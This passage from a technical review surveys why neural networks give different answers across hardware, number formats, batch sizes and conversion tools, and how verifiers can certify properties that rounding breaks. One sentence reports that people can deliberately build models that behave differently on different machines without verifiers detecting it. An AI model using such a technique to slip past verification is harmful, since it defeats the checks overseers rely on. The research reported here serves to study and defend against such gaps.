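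That works only if no input ever falls in the gap. *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (Boche, Fojtik and colleagues, 2024) points out that a designer may want to add a class for unknown or faulty inputs. This class fills the gap and touches the other two, so the new classifier is not computable. A robot that has to recognize unfamiliar objects would need such a class.

The team also considered whether a system could detect its own mistakes and refer them to a person. They conclude that no program can recognize every error when the true function is not computable. But their theorem is about an exact alarm, one that sounds for every wrong answer and for no right one. A more cautious alarm is possible for the threshold at zero. The program reads x to within a millionth and refers the case to a person whenever the approximation is within a millionth of zero. Some referrals are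 unnecessary, and near the edge of that band a referral may depend on how x is represented, but the program never outputs the wrong class.

No learning algorithm can recover every neural network exactly from examples of its behavior. The proof uses pairs of networks that compute nearly the same function but whose weights must be far apart. Examples from the two networks are almost identical, so a computable learning algorithm, which must be continuous, returns almost the same weights for both. Those weights cannot be close to correct for both networks. An algorithm does exist if the learned network only has to match the training examples to within a chosen error. Boche and colleagues admit that this guarantee is weak, because a program could meet it by storing the examples, and that their algorithm is not generally practical.

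### Fixed precision removes the obstacle, but moves the question

If designers restrict inputs to a bounded range and a fixed number of decimal places, only finitely many inputs remain. A program could in principle look up the right class for each one in a table, so every such classifier is computable. Exact learning is also possible when all weights and data are whole numbers. But the proof relies on choosing the training data for each network and encoding all of the network's weights in a single example, so engineers can learn little from it about ordinary training.

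The restricted problem also has to match the original one, and no program can always determine whether it does. Suppose a designer rounds x to the nearest whole number before applying the threshold at zero. Then x = −0.3 becomes 0, and the answer changes from 0 to 1. The rounded version is wrong exactly when x is between −0.5 and 0. Checking whether x lies in that interval requires comparing it with −0.5 and 0, and each comparison is another threshold on a real number. Boche and colleagues proved that the same difficulty arises for any non-computable function of one real number.

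An engineer may still be able to shrink the faulty interval. In this example, rounding to the nearest thousandth would reduce it from half a unit to half a thousandth. The theorem rules out a perfect test of faithfulness for each real input, but most engineering tolerances require much less than that.

### How far the theorems apply to a real controller

A controller never receives an exact real number. A 12-bit distance sensor has 4,096 possible readings, and a program can classify them all correctly under any rule. Ten such sensors have about 10³⁶ possible combinations of readings, which is far too many for a table, but the set is still finite, so the computability obstacle does not apply. Boche and colleagues themselves write that physical measurements usually have limited accuracy.

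The theorems also concern worst cases and do not show how often failures occur. If inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the program that checks the 20th term can be wrong only for inputs within 2⁻²⁰ of zero, which make up less than one in a million. If a vehicle spends much of its time near a decision boundary, the failure rate could be far higher. Boche and colleagues mention measuring the size of the failure set but leave it aside because they want guarantees for individual inputs.

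The drone models' answers differed between the Mac and the robotics board because the two execution stacks carried out the calculation differently. Computability theory did not prevent the machines from agreeing, since the inputs were a finite set of texts, which a computer stores exactly.

The legal paper calls its notion of trustworthiness "rather strict" and says other notions suit practical use better. The original transparency paper also accepts that people could use AI systems that fail the condition, if they acknowledge the drawbacks. Its example is self-driving cars, which people might accept because they reduce accidents on average, although questions of liability would remain. The theorems are therefore good evidence against promising a correct answer for every real input, but they are weak evidence about whether any particular machine is safe.

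### When a proof covers the formula but not the machine

A neural-network verifier is a program that tries to prove a property of one trained network, for example that every image within a small distance of a given photograph gets the same label. A verifier is sound if every property it reports as true is true. A sound verifier may still fail to prove some true properties.

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that rounding can make a verifier's guarantee false. Jia and Rinard took 32 images for each of two small networks, dimmed them until a verifier could only just certify that every nearby image would get the same label, and ran the networks with five implementations of the same arithmetic. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a nearby image that the running network labeled differently. The count ranged from 8 of 64 cases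 for one implementation to 32 of 64 for another, a fast method with larger rounding errors. These rates are weak evidence about ordinary images, because Jia and Rinard deliberately looked for borderline ones.

Many verifiers now account for rounding in their own calculations. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity argue that this is not enough. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the output the network would give in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed network could produce.

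They show the difference with a sum, the simplest piece of a network: 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ in single precision. Evaluated from left to right, the sum is exact at every step and the result is 2. If a chip starts with 2²⁴ and adds the 1s to it one at a time, rounding removes each 1 and the result is 0.

Suppose a verifier uses interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper bound through the calculation and rounds them outward. If it adds from left to right, no rounding occurs and both bounds are 2. These bounds are correct for the exact sum, but they exclude the 0 that the chip can return. If the verifier starts with 2²⁴, as the chip does, its bounds are 0 and 4, which contain both results.

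Szász and colleagues proved that when the machine may add numbers in any order, there is some sum and some order of verification for which the verifier's interval misses a possible output. The verifier could avoid this by finding the orders that give the smallest and largest results, but there are more than 34 million ways to add even ten numbers. Simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, do not always find these orders. The team suspects that the search is NP-hard, which would mean that no known method is fast for all long sums.

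Szász and colleagues also showed that people can deliberately make models behave differently on different machines, and that none of the verifiers they tested reliably detects this.

For models trained in the ordinary way, the gap may be harmless. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested a verifier that calculates exactly on three small image classifiers running in single precision. The false assurances it found in these models involved image changes of about two millionths or less. At the distances normally used, between 0.141 and 0.3, a search found no certified test image with a differently labeled neighbor. In specially constructed models with much larger rounding errors, the search refuted between 0.25% and 7.9% of the certificates. The verifier cannot distinguish the two kinds of model because its method does not account for the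 size of the network's rounding errors.

### Proofs that carry over to the machine

One solution is to fix the order of operations and give it to the verifier. According to Szász and colleagues, interval bounds are practically sound if they follow the machine's exact order, precision and rounding rules. Fixing the order is realistic for a controller with one chip and one fixed program. It is much harder for a server that switches kernels depending on the number of requests, since the proof would have to cover every order the server might use.

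Murray uses a wider bound that holds for every order of addition, so there is no need to know the order or search for the worst one. When a machine adds n products, the rounding error is at most (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 times the sum of their absolute values, plus a tiny allowance for numbers very close to zero. In single precision, u is 2⁻²⁴. For 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴, the bound allows an error of about 8, which gives a range from −6 to 10 that includes both 0 and 2.

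Murray's verifier applies this bound layer by layer and then checks whether

m − Lε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0.

Here m is the computed margin between the predicted class and a rival, ε is the largest allowed change to the input, and L is the most the exact margin can change per unit of change in the input. E₁ bounds the rounding error in the margin at the original input, and E₂ bounds it at any input within ε of the original. If the inequality holds for every rival class, no allowed change to the input can alter the predicted class, even with rounding.

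Accounting for rounding reduced the share of certified inputs by 0.2 to 6.1 percentage points on five of six models. On the sixth, which classifies small color photographs, the share fell from 46.1% to 18.9%. Murray raised it to 33.0% by also running the model in double precision and measuring the actual rounding error.

A computer has checked the mathematical theory behind the method, but not the program that applies it. The method covers fairly simple networks and assumes that the machine rounds every operation by the IEEE 754 rules. Most matrix units in AI chips do not round this way, and the method does not cover hardware-specific kernels. It certified nothing in half precision because the bounds become too wide. These limits exclude the usual ways of running a large language model.

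Another approach is to verify the program code itself, including its floating-point arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what such a check can find. The function x/(1 + |x|), which some networks apply after each sum, never decreases in exact arithmetic. In single precision, it falls from 0.9375 to 0.93749994 when x rises from 15 to about 15.000003, because the computer rounds the denominator up. The team tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict for 11% of them and an incorrect one for 3%. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. The largest network in the test had about 170,000 weights, roughly 15,000 times fewer than LFM2 2.6B.

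Fixed-point arithmetic stores every number as a whole multiple of a fixed step, so a computer can add the numbers as integers. The total is then the same in every order, provided no intermediate total exceeds the largest number the format can hold. With 32-bit integers, for example, 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ is 2 however the chip groups the terms. Szász and colleagues name this approach as a way to make practically sound verification possible, because the rounding error has a known limit.

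Jia and Rinard describe a related method for machines that still use floating-point arithmetic. Suppose a layer's inputs and weights are all multiples of 1/16. Every exact sum of their products is then a multiple of 1/256, or about 0.0039. If every machine's error is less than half of 1/256, rounding each result to the nearest multiple recovers the exact sum. Different chips may make different errors, but they all pass the same number to the next layer, and the verifier can analyze that number too.

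## Experiments that change the hardware, number format or server load

Experimenters can measure how much the equipment matters by keeping a model's weights and inputs fixed and changing only the machine that runs it, or how that machine does arithmetic. The size of the effect depends on what they compare. The model's internal values usually differ between machines, its decisions differ less often, and its average accuracy may barely change.

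### Image classifiers on 75 platforms

Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (2023), ran trained image classifiers on 75 platforms that used the same version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning framework, but differed in their combination of processor design, core count and memory. Given the same model and image, the platforms produced up to 26 different lists of class probabilities.

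The 64 platforms that ran the models on CPUs gave between 3 and 16 different results, depending on the model, and each platform repeated its own result exactly. The results differed mainly because the chips' instructions had different widths, meaning the number of values one instruction can process at once. A chip that handles 16 numbers at a time groups a long sum differently from one that handles eight. Across nine processor designs, using 32 cores instead of two reduced the number of different results from five to three, because each core's share of the work became too small for the widest instructions.

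The 11 GPU platforms were less repeatable, and 39 of 99 outputs varied from run to run. Like PyTorch, TensorFlow can pick algorithms by timing them, and it did not always pick the same ones. On one GPU, 33 runs with the same image used six different sequences of algorithms and gave four different results.

These differences rarely changed the label of a natural image, although Schlögl and colleagues give no rate. For the label to change, the probabilities of the top two labels have to be almost equal. In an example from their conference slides, two Intel chips labeled an image "shirt" with a probability of 0.50000011, while an AMD chip labeled it "coat" with 0.49999996. The team had shown earlier that people can find such images deliberately.

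On a smaller set of CPU platforms, one classifier gave nine different results in single precision, four in double precision and three in half precision. A lower-precision format may produce fewer distinct outputs because its coarser rounding can merge nearly equal results. The outputs that still differ are then further apart, and these larger differences matter more for a language model that makes thousands of choices in a row.

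### Chip type, chip count, batch size and format in language models

Yuan and colleagues tested four language models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Two were reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and two were ordinary instruction-following models. Each model answered every question under 12 setups, which varied the GPU type (A100 or L40S), the number of GPUs sharing the work (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32). The team repeated this in bfloat16, half precision and single precision, always with greedy decoding.

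The table gives the results for MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A problem counts as divergent if any of the 12 texts differs from the others, so the share of divergent problems is higher than the chance that two particular setups give different texts. The standard deviation measures how far a setup's score typically lies from the average of the 12.

| Model | Divergent problems: bfloat16 | half | single | Standard deviation of accuracy, in points: bfloat16 | half | single |
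|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 99.6% | 86.0% | 5.8% | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 100% | 87.8% | 6.0% | 1.59 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 90.2% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.6% | 36.0% | 9.2% | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

(For the first model in single precision, the paper's main text gives 2.2% instead of 5.8%.)

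The texts also diverged later in more precise formats. With the first model, they diverged at about the 65th token on average in bfloat16, the 395th in half precision and the 1,826th in single precision. Even in single precision, the two reasoning models gave more than one text for 24% and 30% of the questions in the hardest programming set.

Reasoning models write more, so there are more chances for a token to change. The team let them produce up to 32,768 tokens, compared with 2,048 for the other two models. Reasoning models' top candidates for the next token also tend to be closer in probability. Du and colleagues compared reasoning and instruction-following models of the same size in bfloat16 and half precision. The reasoning models had near-ties 1.7 times as often, and the share of prompts that produced identical text in both formats was 10 to 15 percentage points lower.

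The paper's best-known figures, a variation of up to 9% in accuracy and 9,000 tokens in answer length, are standard deviations measured on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems. The gap between the best and worst setups was therefore larger. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in bfloat16, the standard deviation of accuracy was 9.15 points, and the standard deviation of answer length for a given problem averaged about 9,190 tokens. In single precision, both were zero. The two ordinary models varied by less than 2 points in accuracy and about 120 to 210 tokens in length.

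Much of the 9% is due to the test's small size. One problem out of 30 is worth 3.3 points, and the share of heads in 30 fair coin tosses has a standard deviation of 9.1 points. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's accuracy varied by only about 1 point, even though almost every output diverged. The AIME figure is therefore good evidence that one run on a small test is unreliable, but not that changing the GPU makes a model 9% worse.

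Yuan and colleagues also tried to separate the effects of the three hardware settings. Accuracy showed no clear pattern, so they measured how much the probability of the top token varied before the texts diverged. Larger batches usually reduced this variation. Using four L40S GPUs instead of two generally increased it, but on A100s the number of GPUs had no consistent effect. The number format mattered far more. On MATH500, the first model's probabilities varied by about 0.4 percentage points in bfloat16 and 0.05 in half precision, a sevenfold difference that is close to the eightfold difference between the two formats' rounding steps.

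When a chatbot picks tokens at random, its answers vary even on the same hardware, and averaging many answers hides most of the hardware's effect. With 16 random answers averaged per AIME problem, the first model's accuracy in bfloat16 varied by 1.7 points across six setups, and with 64 answers it varied by 0.4 points. In single precision, accuracy varied by 0.7 points with 64 answers, more than in bfloat16, so most of the remaining variation probably came from random sampling.

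### Why one server gives different answers to the same question

Yuan and colleagues write that parallel threads can finish in a different order on each run, which can change the order in which numbers are added. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) argues that this is rarely why a language model's answers vary between runs. The company's researchers multiplied the same two bfloat16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same bits every time. They also computed the first row of a product by itself and again as part of a 2,048-row batch, and the results differed.

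The difference arises because the software tries to use all of a GPU's many cores. A large batch provides enough rows for each core to add up whole sums. With a small batch some cores would sit idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and then combine the parts. Each method gives the same result every time it is used, but the two methods can give different results, and the batch size determines which one the software uses. Users cannot see how many other people are sending requests, so the answer seems to them to change at random.

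The researchers sent Qwen3-235B, a model with 235 billion weights, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding. They got 80 different texts of 1,000 tokens each, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the researchers switched to kernels that add in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. This is strong evidence that the batch caused the variation, at least on that server. Both birthplaces are correct, and the researchers did not check how often the 80 texts contradicted one another.

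Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, studied how an inspector could rerun an AI data center's work to check a claim about what the center had computed. In these tests, a request's result never depended on the content of the other requests in its batch, only on the shape of the batch, and only in some cases. Changing the batch size made no difference while a model was reading prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, and some neighboring batch sizes, such as 4 and 5, gave identical results while it was writing.

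Cankaya also found an exception to the rule that repeating an operation gives exactly the same result. A version of Qwen3-8B with 4-bit weights gave different probabilities on repeated runs when the server used one kernel. That kernel lets each thread add its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition depends on timing. With another kernel, the same weights gave repeatable results. Timing can therefore change results, but only in software that contains such operations.

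### Which chips give identical results

To locate the boundaries between chips, Cankaya ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in half precision on seven NVIDIA products, ten times on each, with the same prompt of 1,134 tokens and a batch of one. Each product repeated its own internal numbers exactly. The distances between products fell into clear groups:

| Products | Distance between their internal numbers |
|---|---|
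| A100 with two different connectors | 0 |
| Two versions of the H100, and the H200 | 0 |
| A100 and H100 | 0.526 |
| A100 and A40 | 0.496 |
| A100 and L40S | 0.450 |
| H100 and L40S | 0.456 |

The distance has no natural scale, so the zeros are the most informative entries. The H100 and H200 have different memory but do arithmetic in the same way, and their results matched in every bit. Two A100s rented from different companies also matched, so manufacturing differences are unlikely to explain the nonzero distances. All the nonzero distances are between products whose processors have different designs. NVIDIA's family names don't reliably identify which products share a design, because the A100 and A40 have different designs but are both sold as Ampere products.

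Even chips with the same arithmetic circuits can give different results. The A100 and L40S are 0.450 apart here, although Khattak and Mikaitis found that their matrix units behave identically in the formats they share. The software probably chose different kernels for the two chips.

The effect of using more GPUs depends on how they share the work. When Cankaya gave each GPU a set of whole layers, the results were the same on one, two and four GPUs, since the GPUs only passed finished results to each other. When GPUs split each multiplication, they must also combine partial sums, so an exact match also requires the same number of GPUs. Yuan and colleagues varied the number of GPUs while splitting multiplications this way.

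Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the GPUs' rounding on an ordinary CPU. It reproduced the tested parts of a small language model bit for bit on the A100, L40, L40S and H100, except on an H100 with a short input, where NVIDIA's library used a kernel whose workings are not public. Most of the variation between these chips is therefore predictable if someone records the chip, the software and the batch size.

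These differences are regular enough to reveal which hardware and software produced an answer. Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, asked three models thousands of questions on 30 combinations of GPU, serving program and attention code, the part of the software that relates each token to earlier ones. With greedy decoding, a classifier given only the answers identified all three components every time, and as few as 113 prompts were enough. When the models sampled tokens with low randomness, the classifier still identified the GPU in 78% of cases on average, compared with 33% for guessing among the three types. The team held the batch position fixed, so a busy public server would be harder to identify.

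One test question was "Did England lose a game in the 1966 World Cup?" The correct answer is no. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave "yes" a probability of 38% on an A100 and 50% on an H100 with the same serving program. The attention code also differed between these two runs, so they cannot show how much the GPU contributed. Changing only the serving program on the H100 then raised "yes" to 56%, which made it the model's answer. Across the three runs, the gap between the two logits went from 0.5 in favor of "no" to zero, then to 0.25 in favor of "yes".

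### Chips from different manufacturers

*Mind the Gap* compares chips from five manufacturers. The researchers built 100,000 test models by joining random pieces of about 4,000 real ones, and used the 87,840 that ran on every chip. They gave each model the same random inputs and counted two outputs as different only if the gap exceeded 0.0005 plus 0.01% of the value, which excludes the smallest rounding errors. Outputs differed from those on NVIDIA's H200 for 0.2% of models on AMD's MI300X, 0.4% on Intel's Max 1100, 5.1% on Huawei's Ascend 910B and 14.1% on Apple's M4 Pro.

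Many of these differences were faults. The researchers found 13 operations on the Huawei chip that returned wrong values, data types or shapes, and 11 faulty ones on the Mac. On the Mac, a common operation that adds elements around the edge of an array overwrote existing data when the added edge exceeded a certain size, such as 65,536 elements. Unlike a rounding error, such a fault can change a decision that was not close.

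The chips also differed in how they handled errors. Software normally marks an invalid result as NaN ("not a number"), and later steps should preserve that value so that an engineer notices it. Some common operations on the Mac turned NaN into zero without warning. In about 1,700 cases where a model used an index past the end of an array, NVIDIA's and Intel's software stopped with an error, but AMD's continued and returned output that could look normal. For a controller, that could be worse than a crash, because a crash would alert the operator to the problem.

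The percentages do not apply directly to ordinary models, because the experiment used random inputs and random combinations of operations, and such combinations reach rare cases that engineers usually avoid. The experiment is better at finding faults than at predicting how often they will occur in real products.

### Exact sums are not enough

Adding integers in any order gives the same total, so 8-bit integer models might avoid rounding differences altogether. *The Integer Alibi* (Chen, 2026) tested this on two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 8 billion weights, by replacing only the kernel that multiplies 8-bit integers and keeping the GPU, serving program, model file and prompts fixed.

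Switching kernels changed the smaller model's text for all 64 prompts and the larger model's for all 16. When Chen restarted the smaller model, each kernel reproduced its own texts exactly, so neither was erratic. Because one changed token can alter all the text after it, he also gave both versions the same preceding text at every step and compared their next tokens. These differed at 769 of 16,384 positions (4.7%), mostly where the margin was small.

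Chen checked that no integer total came close to the largest number the format can hold, so both kernels had to reach the same total. Each kernel then converts that total back into a floating-point number by multiplying it by two scale factors, one for the inputs and one for the weights. One kernel may multiply the total by each factor in turn, while another multiplies the factors together first, and the two methods can round differently. When Chen fed identical integers to both kernels, about five in a million results differed, each by a single bfloat16 step.

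He confirmed the cause by changing the scale factors to powers of two. Multiplying by a power of two changes only a number's exponent, so it normally causes no rounding. Both kernels then gave identical results in all 448 layers of the two models, and all the texts he compared matched, eight for the smaller model and 16 for the larger. The test is convincing because it removes the suspected cause without changing the rest of the calculation. It also shows that, in a serving system, a few one-step differences per million numbers can change the text for every prompt.

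Integer sums still vary less between kernels than sums in short floating-point formats. Two kernels for 8-bit floating-point numbers gave different results for 8% of sums of 512 products and 53% of sums of 32,768. For 8-bit integers, only about two to eight results per million differed over the same range. Chen used one GPU and one model family, and did not measure whether the changed texts made the answers worse.

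### Rounding differences compared with quantization

Quantization changes the stored weights, while a rounding difference comes only from the arithmetic done with them. For example, if an engineer stores weights in steps of 0.05, a weight of 0.137 becomes 0.15 on every chip.

Switching between two 16-bit formats can change both the stored weights and the arithmetic. In Du and colleagues' TinyLlama test, 41 of the 100 pairs of texts matched. When the team kept the weights as each format had stored them but did all the calculations in single precision, 88 pairs matched. The 12 remaining mismatches must come from weights that the two formats had rounded differently, so most of the original 59 came from the arithmetic.

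Stronger quantization has a much larger effect on the numbers inside a model. Cankaya compared the token probabilities of two 4-bit versions of Qwen3-8B, made by different methods, with one running on an A100 and the other on an H100. The distance between them was 21 to 27 times the distance caused by changing the GPU alone. In a similar test on Qwen2.5-7B, using different attention code gave 5 to 10 times the distance. Using a different batch size gave about the same distance as changing the GPU alone, so any effect of batch size was too small to detect alongside the GPU's effect.

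The gap between quantization and a change of machine is narrower in accuracy. In the drone test by Michelson and colleagues, LFM2 2.6B lost 1.25 points of accuracy from quantization and 1.0 point from the move to the robotics board. Yuan and colleagues' bfloat16 results on MATH500 also varied by about 1 point between setups. A mild quantization and a change of machine can therefore have similar effects on a total score, even though quantization changes the model's numbers far more. The total score is a poor measure of either effect because it doesn't show how many individual answers changed.

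### Why accuracy can stay the same when many answers change

Few experiments measure the internal numbers, the decisions and the accuracy together.

| Experiment | Difference inside the model | Decisions that changed | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schlögl and colleagues: image classifiers on 75 platforms | Up to 26 different outputs for one image | Rare; no rate given | Not noticeable |
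| Yuan and colleagues: 12 setups, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500, bfloat16 | Top token's probability varied by about 0.4 points | Texts diverged on 99.6% of problems | Standard deviation of 1.04 points |
| Thinking Machines Lab: one prompt sent 1,000 times | Not reported | 80 different texts | Not measured |
| Chen: one integer kernel replaced, Qwen3-1.7B | About 5 results in a million, by one bfloat16 step | 4.7% of tokens; all 64 texts | Not measured |
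| Du and colleagues: bfloat16 and half precision, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Not reported for this comparison | 82% of texts; 19% of answers switched between right and wrong | 1 point |
| Michelson and colleagues: Mac and robotics board, LFM2 2.6B | Not reported | 11.2% of answers | 1.0 point |

When a model's text changes, the result often stays the same. The model may write "that" instead of "the", or express the same solution in other words. Du and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct write 164 short programs twice, running the model once in each of the two 16-bit formats. Only 26% of the pairs matched token for token, but in 98% of them both programs passed the tests or both failed.

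When answers switch between right and wrong, the gains and losses largely cancel. Suppose that, out of N answers, b are right only on the first machine and c only on the second. Then b + c answers switch, but accuracy changes by only |b − c|/N. In Du and colleagues' mathematics test, b was 9, c was 10 and N was 100, so 19 answers switched but accuracy rose only from 27% to 28%. In the drone test, 138 answers switched, but the number of right answers changed by only 20 out of 1,999. A change from one wrong answer to another does not affect the score.

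Rounding doesn't tend to favor the right answer, so each switch is roughly as likely to help as to hurt. If the switches are also independent, the difference b − c will typically be about √(b + c). For the drone test that is about 12 questions, or 0.6 points, so the observed difference of 20 could be due to chance. On a larger test, the net change is typically a smaller share of the questions. With 100,000 questions and the same rate of switching, about 6,900 answers would change between right and wrong, but the score would typically change by less than 0.1 points.

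The share of answers that switch under a given change of number format also depends on the model. When Du and colleagues repeated the mathematics test with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which got 66% right, only 2% of answers switched. Two models are too few to show whether more accurate models always switch fewer answers.

The cancellation argument depends on both machines making errors of about the same size. A faulty operation or coarse quantization adds much larger errors on one machine only, and these turn more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. The resulting loss of accuracy does not shrink as the test grows, so a drop of several points on a large test is better evidence of a fault or a changed model than of ordinary rounding.

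## Experiments that change the programming language, framework or input preparation

Software can change a model's answers even when the chip and the weights stay the same. Some of these changes come from rounding, and others come from bugs or default settings. A wide margin protects a decision from rounding, but not necessarily from a bug or a changed setting.

### Why the language itself rarely matters

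Most people write machine-learning programs in Python, which leaves most of the arithmetic to compiled libraries, mainly written in C or C++. Programs in other languages, such as C#, Rust or JavaScript, can call the same libraries through interfaces called bindings. Programs in different languages should therefore get the same results on the same chip if they use the same version of the library with the same settings. For this reason, *How Fast Can Reward Models Score?* (2026) uses the same release of ONNX Runtime, a library that runs trained models, for both the C++ and Python programs it compares. The cosmology packages CLASS and CAMB are a different case because each has its own independently written code for the calculations.

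Languages also differ in their number types. An ordinary decimal number has double precision in Python, while C#'s "float" type has single precision. Suppose a program sounds an alarm if a model's result exceeds 0.1, and the model returns 0.1 in single precision, which the computer stores as about 0.1000000015. If the program stores its threshold in double precision, the threshold is almost exactly 0.1 and the alarm sounds. If it stores the threshold in single precision, the two numbers are equal and the alarm does not sound.

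In *Studying the Impact of TensorFlow and PyTorch Bindings*, Li, Rajbahadur and Bezemer (2024) tested bindings in Python, C#, Rust and JavaScript. They trained models in Python and loaded them through every binding that supported them. Test accuracy was identical on CPU and GPU for all bindings except PyTorch's C# binding, where the accuracy of three models differed by up to 1%. The cause was a bug involving dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network. The software should disable dropout after training, but the binding did not pass that instruction to every part of the model. A later release fixed this. The study compared accuracy, not individual answers, so it could have missed changes in answers that canceled out, but exact cancellation in so many tests is unlikely.

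Training from scratch gave larger differences, even though the team used the same data, settings and seeds in each language. Over five runs, the image classifier VGG-16 averaged 83.8% accuracy with TensorFlow's C# binding, 84.8% with Python and 85.6% with JavaScript. A text classifier averaged 85.5% with PyTorch's C# binding, 87.0% with Rust and 87.9% with Python. For each of two small digit classifiers, accuracy varied between languages by at most 0.2 percentage points.

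The paper suggests that the languages' different numerical precision may cause small differences that build up during training. This is a guess, and it fits poorly with the fact that every binding uses the same core for the heavy arithmetic. The same seed may also produce different starting weights in different bindings. Missing features can change the training too. TensorFlow's C# binding did not support momentum or weight decay, two common training options, so the team turned them off in every language. An engineer who used both in Python and then moved to C# would have had to train the model without them, and so with a different algorithm.

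### From the training framework to the device

Moving a trained model to a phone, camera or robot usually involves much more than a change of language. Su, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From PyTorch to the NPU*, describe how engineers take a PyTorch model to AI chips from several makers. The usual first stop is ONNX, a common file format for exchanging models between frameworks. Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues (2023), in *Interoperability in Deep Learning*, break that conversion into stages. For an image classifier, the whole route looks like this:

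| Step | What the software does | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Export | Records the model's operations, often by running it on a sample input | Branches that the sample did not use may be missing |
| Translation to ONNX | Replaces each operation with one or more ONNX operations | A replacement may follow slightly different rules |
| Optimization | Merges, reorders or removes operations | Rounding, or the function itself if a rule is faulty |
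| Conversion for the chip | Fixes the image size, replaces operations the chip lacks, and rearranges data in memory | The order of the data, or how the model handles other image sizes |
| Quantization (optional) | Stores numbers in fewer bits | The weights, and the range of values the model can represent |
| Compilation | Chooses kernels for the chip | Rounding |
| Application code | Prepares the input and reads the output | Resizing, color order, and the scale of the scores |

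For example, one PyTorch operation returns both the largest value in each row and its position. The ONNX version needs two operations, one for the value and one for the position. If two entries in a row tie for the largest value, both versions must return the same position, or the result changes even without rounding error.

*Tensor-Algebraic Property Skeletons* (2026) describes a bug in ONNX-MLIR, a compiler for ONNX models. One operation should rearrange a small two-channel image into the order a, e, b, f, c, g, d, h, but the compiler returned a, b, c, d, e, f, g, h. All eight values are exact, but six are in the wrong place, so more precise arithmetic would not fix the error. *AIPC* (2026), a paper on automating model conversion, lists data in the wrong order and all-zero outputs among the problems that can remain after a model converts successfully.

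### How often conversion changes a decision

Engineers look for conversion faults by running the same model in two systems and comparing the outputs, a method called differential testing. Early tools included CRADLE (2019) and Audee (2020). Later tools generated unusual models automatically to reach rarely used code. *NNSmith* (2022) found 72 new bugs, 17 of which gave wrong results without crashing, and *WhiteFox* (2023) found 101, including 37 that made the compiler produce an incorrect program. These counts don't measure how often users run into the faults.

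Jajal and colleagues estimated how often conversion changes a model's outputs by running 1,761 published models and thousands of randomly generated ones through two ONNX converters. Among the conversions that ran, 20 of 2,593 from published models (0.8%) and 320 of 1,244 from generated models (26%) gave outputs that differed from the original by more than 10⁻⁷. Some of these differences could be rounding, because the threshold is smaller than the gap between neighboring single-precision numbers just above 1. But in 312 of the 320 generated cases, the model contained a sequence of operations that never occurred in a model that converted correctly, which suggests that the converters mishandle some unusual combinations. The converters' own test suites contained few of those sequences.

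*One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (Rane, 2026) converted four image classifiers and one text classifier with four widely used tools, then counted changed decisions on 7,854 images and 1,938 sentences. None of the 34 strict single-precision conversions changed any decisions. TensorRT, NVIDIA's compiler, changed nine decisions (0.11%) by one image classifier under its default settings, which allow it to use TF32 even for a single-precision model. TF32 keeps 11 significant binary digits instead of 24.

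Converting the models to 8-bit integers had much larger effects:

| Model and conversion tool | Changed decisions | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, LiteRT | 2.42% | −0.42 |
| ResNet-50, ONNX Runtime | 4.07% | −0.15 |
| DeiT tiny, LiteRT | 3.65% | −0.06 |
| EfficientNet B0, ExecuTorch | 16.97% | −9.33 |
| EfficientNet B0, TensorRT | 98.13% | −84.25 |

An accuracy check would catch both EfficientNet failures but could easily pass the first three conversions. With ONNX Runtime, the 8-bit ResNet-50 correctly labeled 102 images that the original got wrong and mislabeled 114 that the original got right. About 100 other images changed from one wrong label to another.

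Part of this effect comes from the choice of data. An 8-bit number has only 256 possible values, so the software runs the model on sample images to set the range those values cover. Rane converted ResNet-50 twice with the same ONNX Runtime recipe but different sets of 256 sample images. The two versions differed on 3.44% of decisions, almost as many as had changed when the original model was converted.

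When accuracy held up after conversion, most of the decisions that changed had been close. For DeiT tiny, 84% of the changes with LiteRT were in the tenth of images with the smallest margins. Margins predicted changes less well in the conversions that damaged accuracy, because those also flipped confident decisions. Rane ran the phone tools on an ordinary computer processor, so rates on phones may differ. Rane also notes that LiteRT's 8-bit models can return whole-number codes, which give the wrong values if a program reads them as scores without converting them.

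### What compilers change

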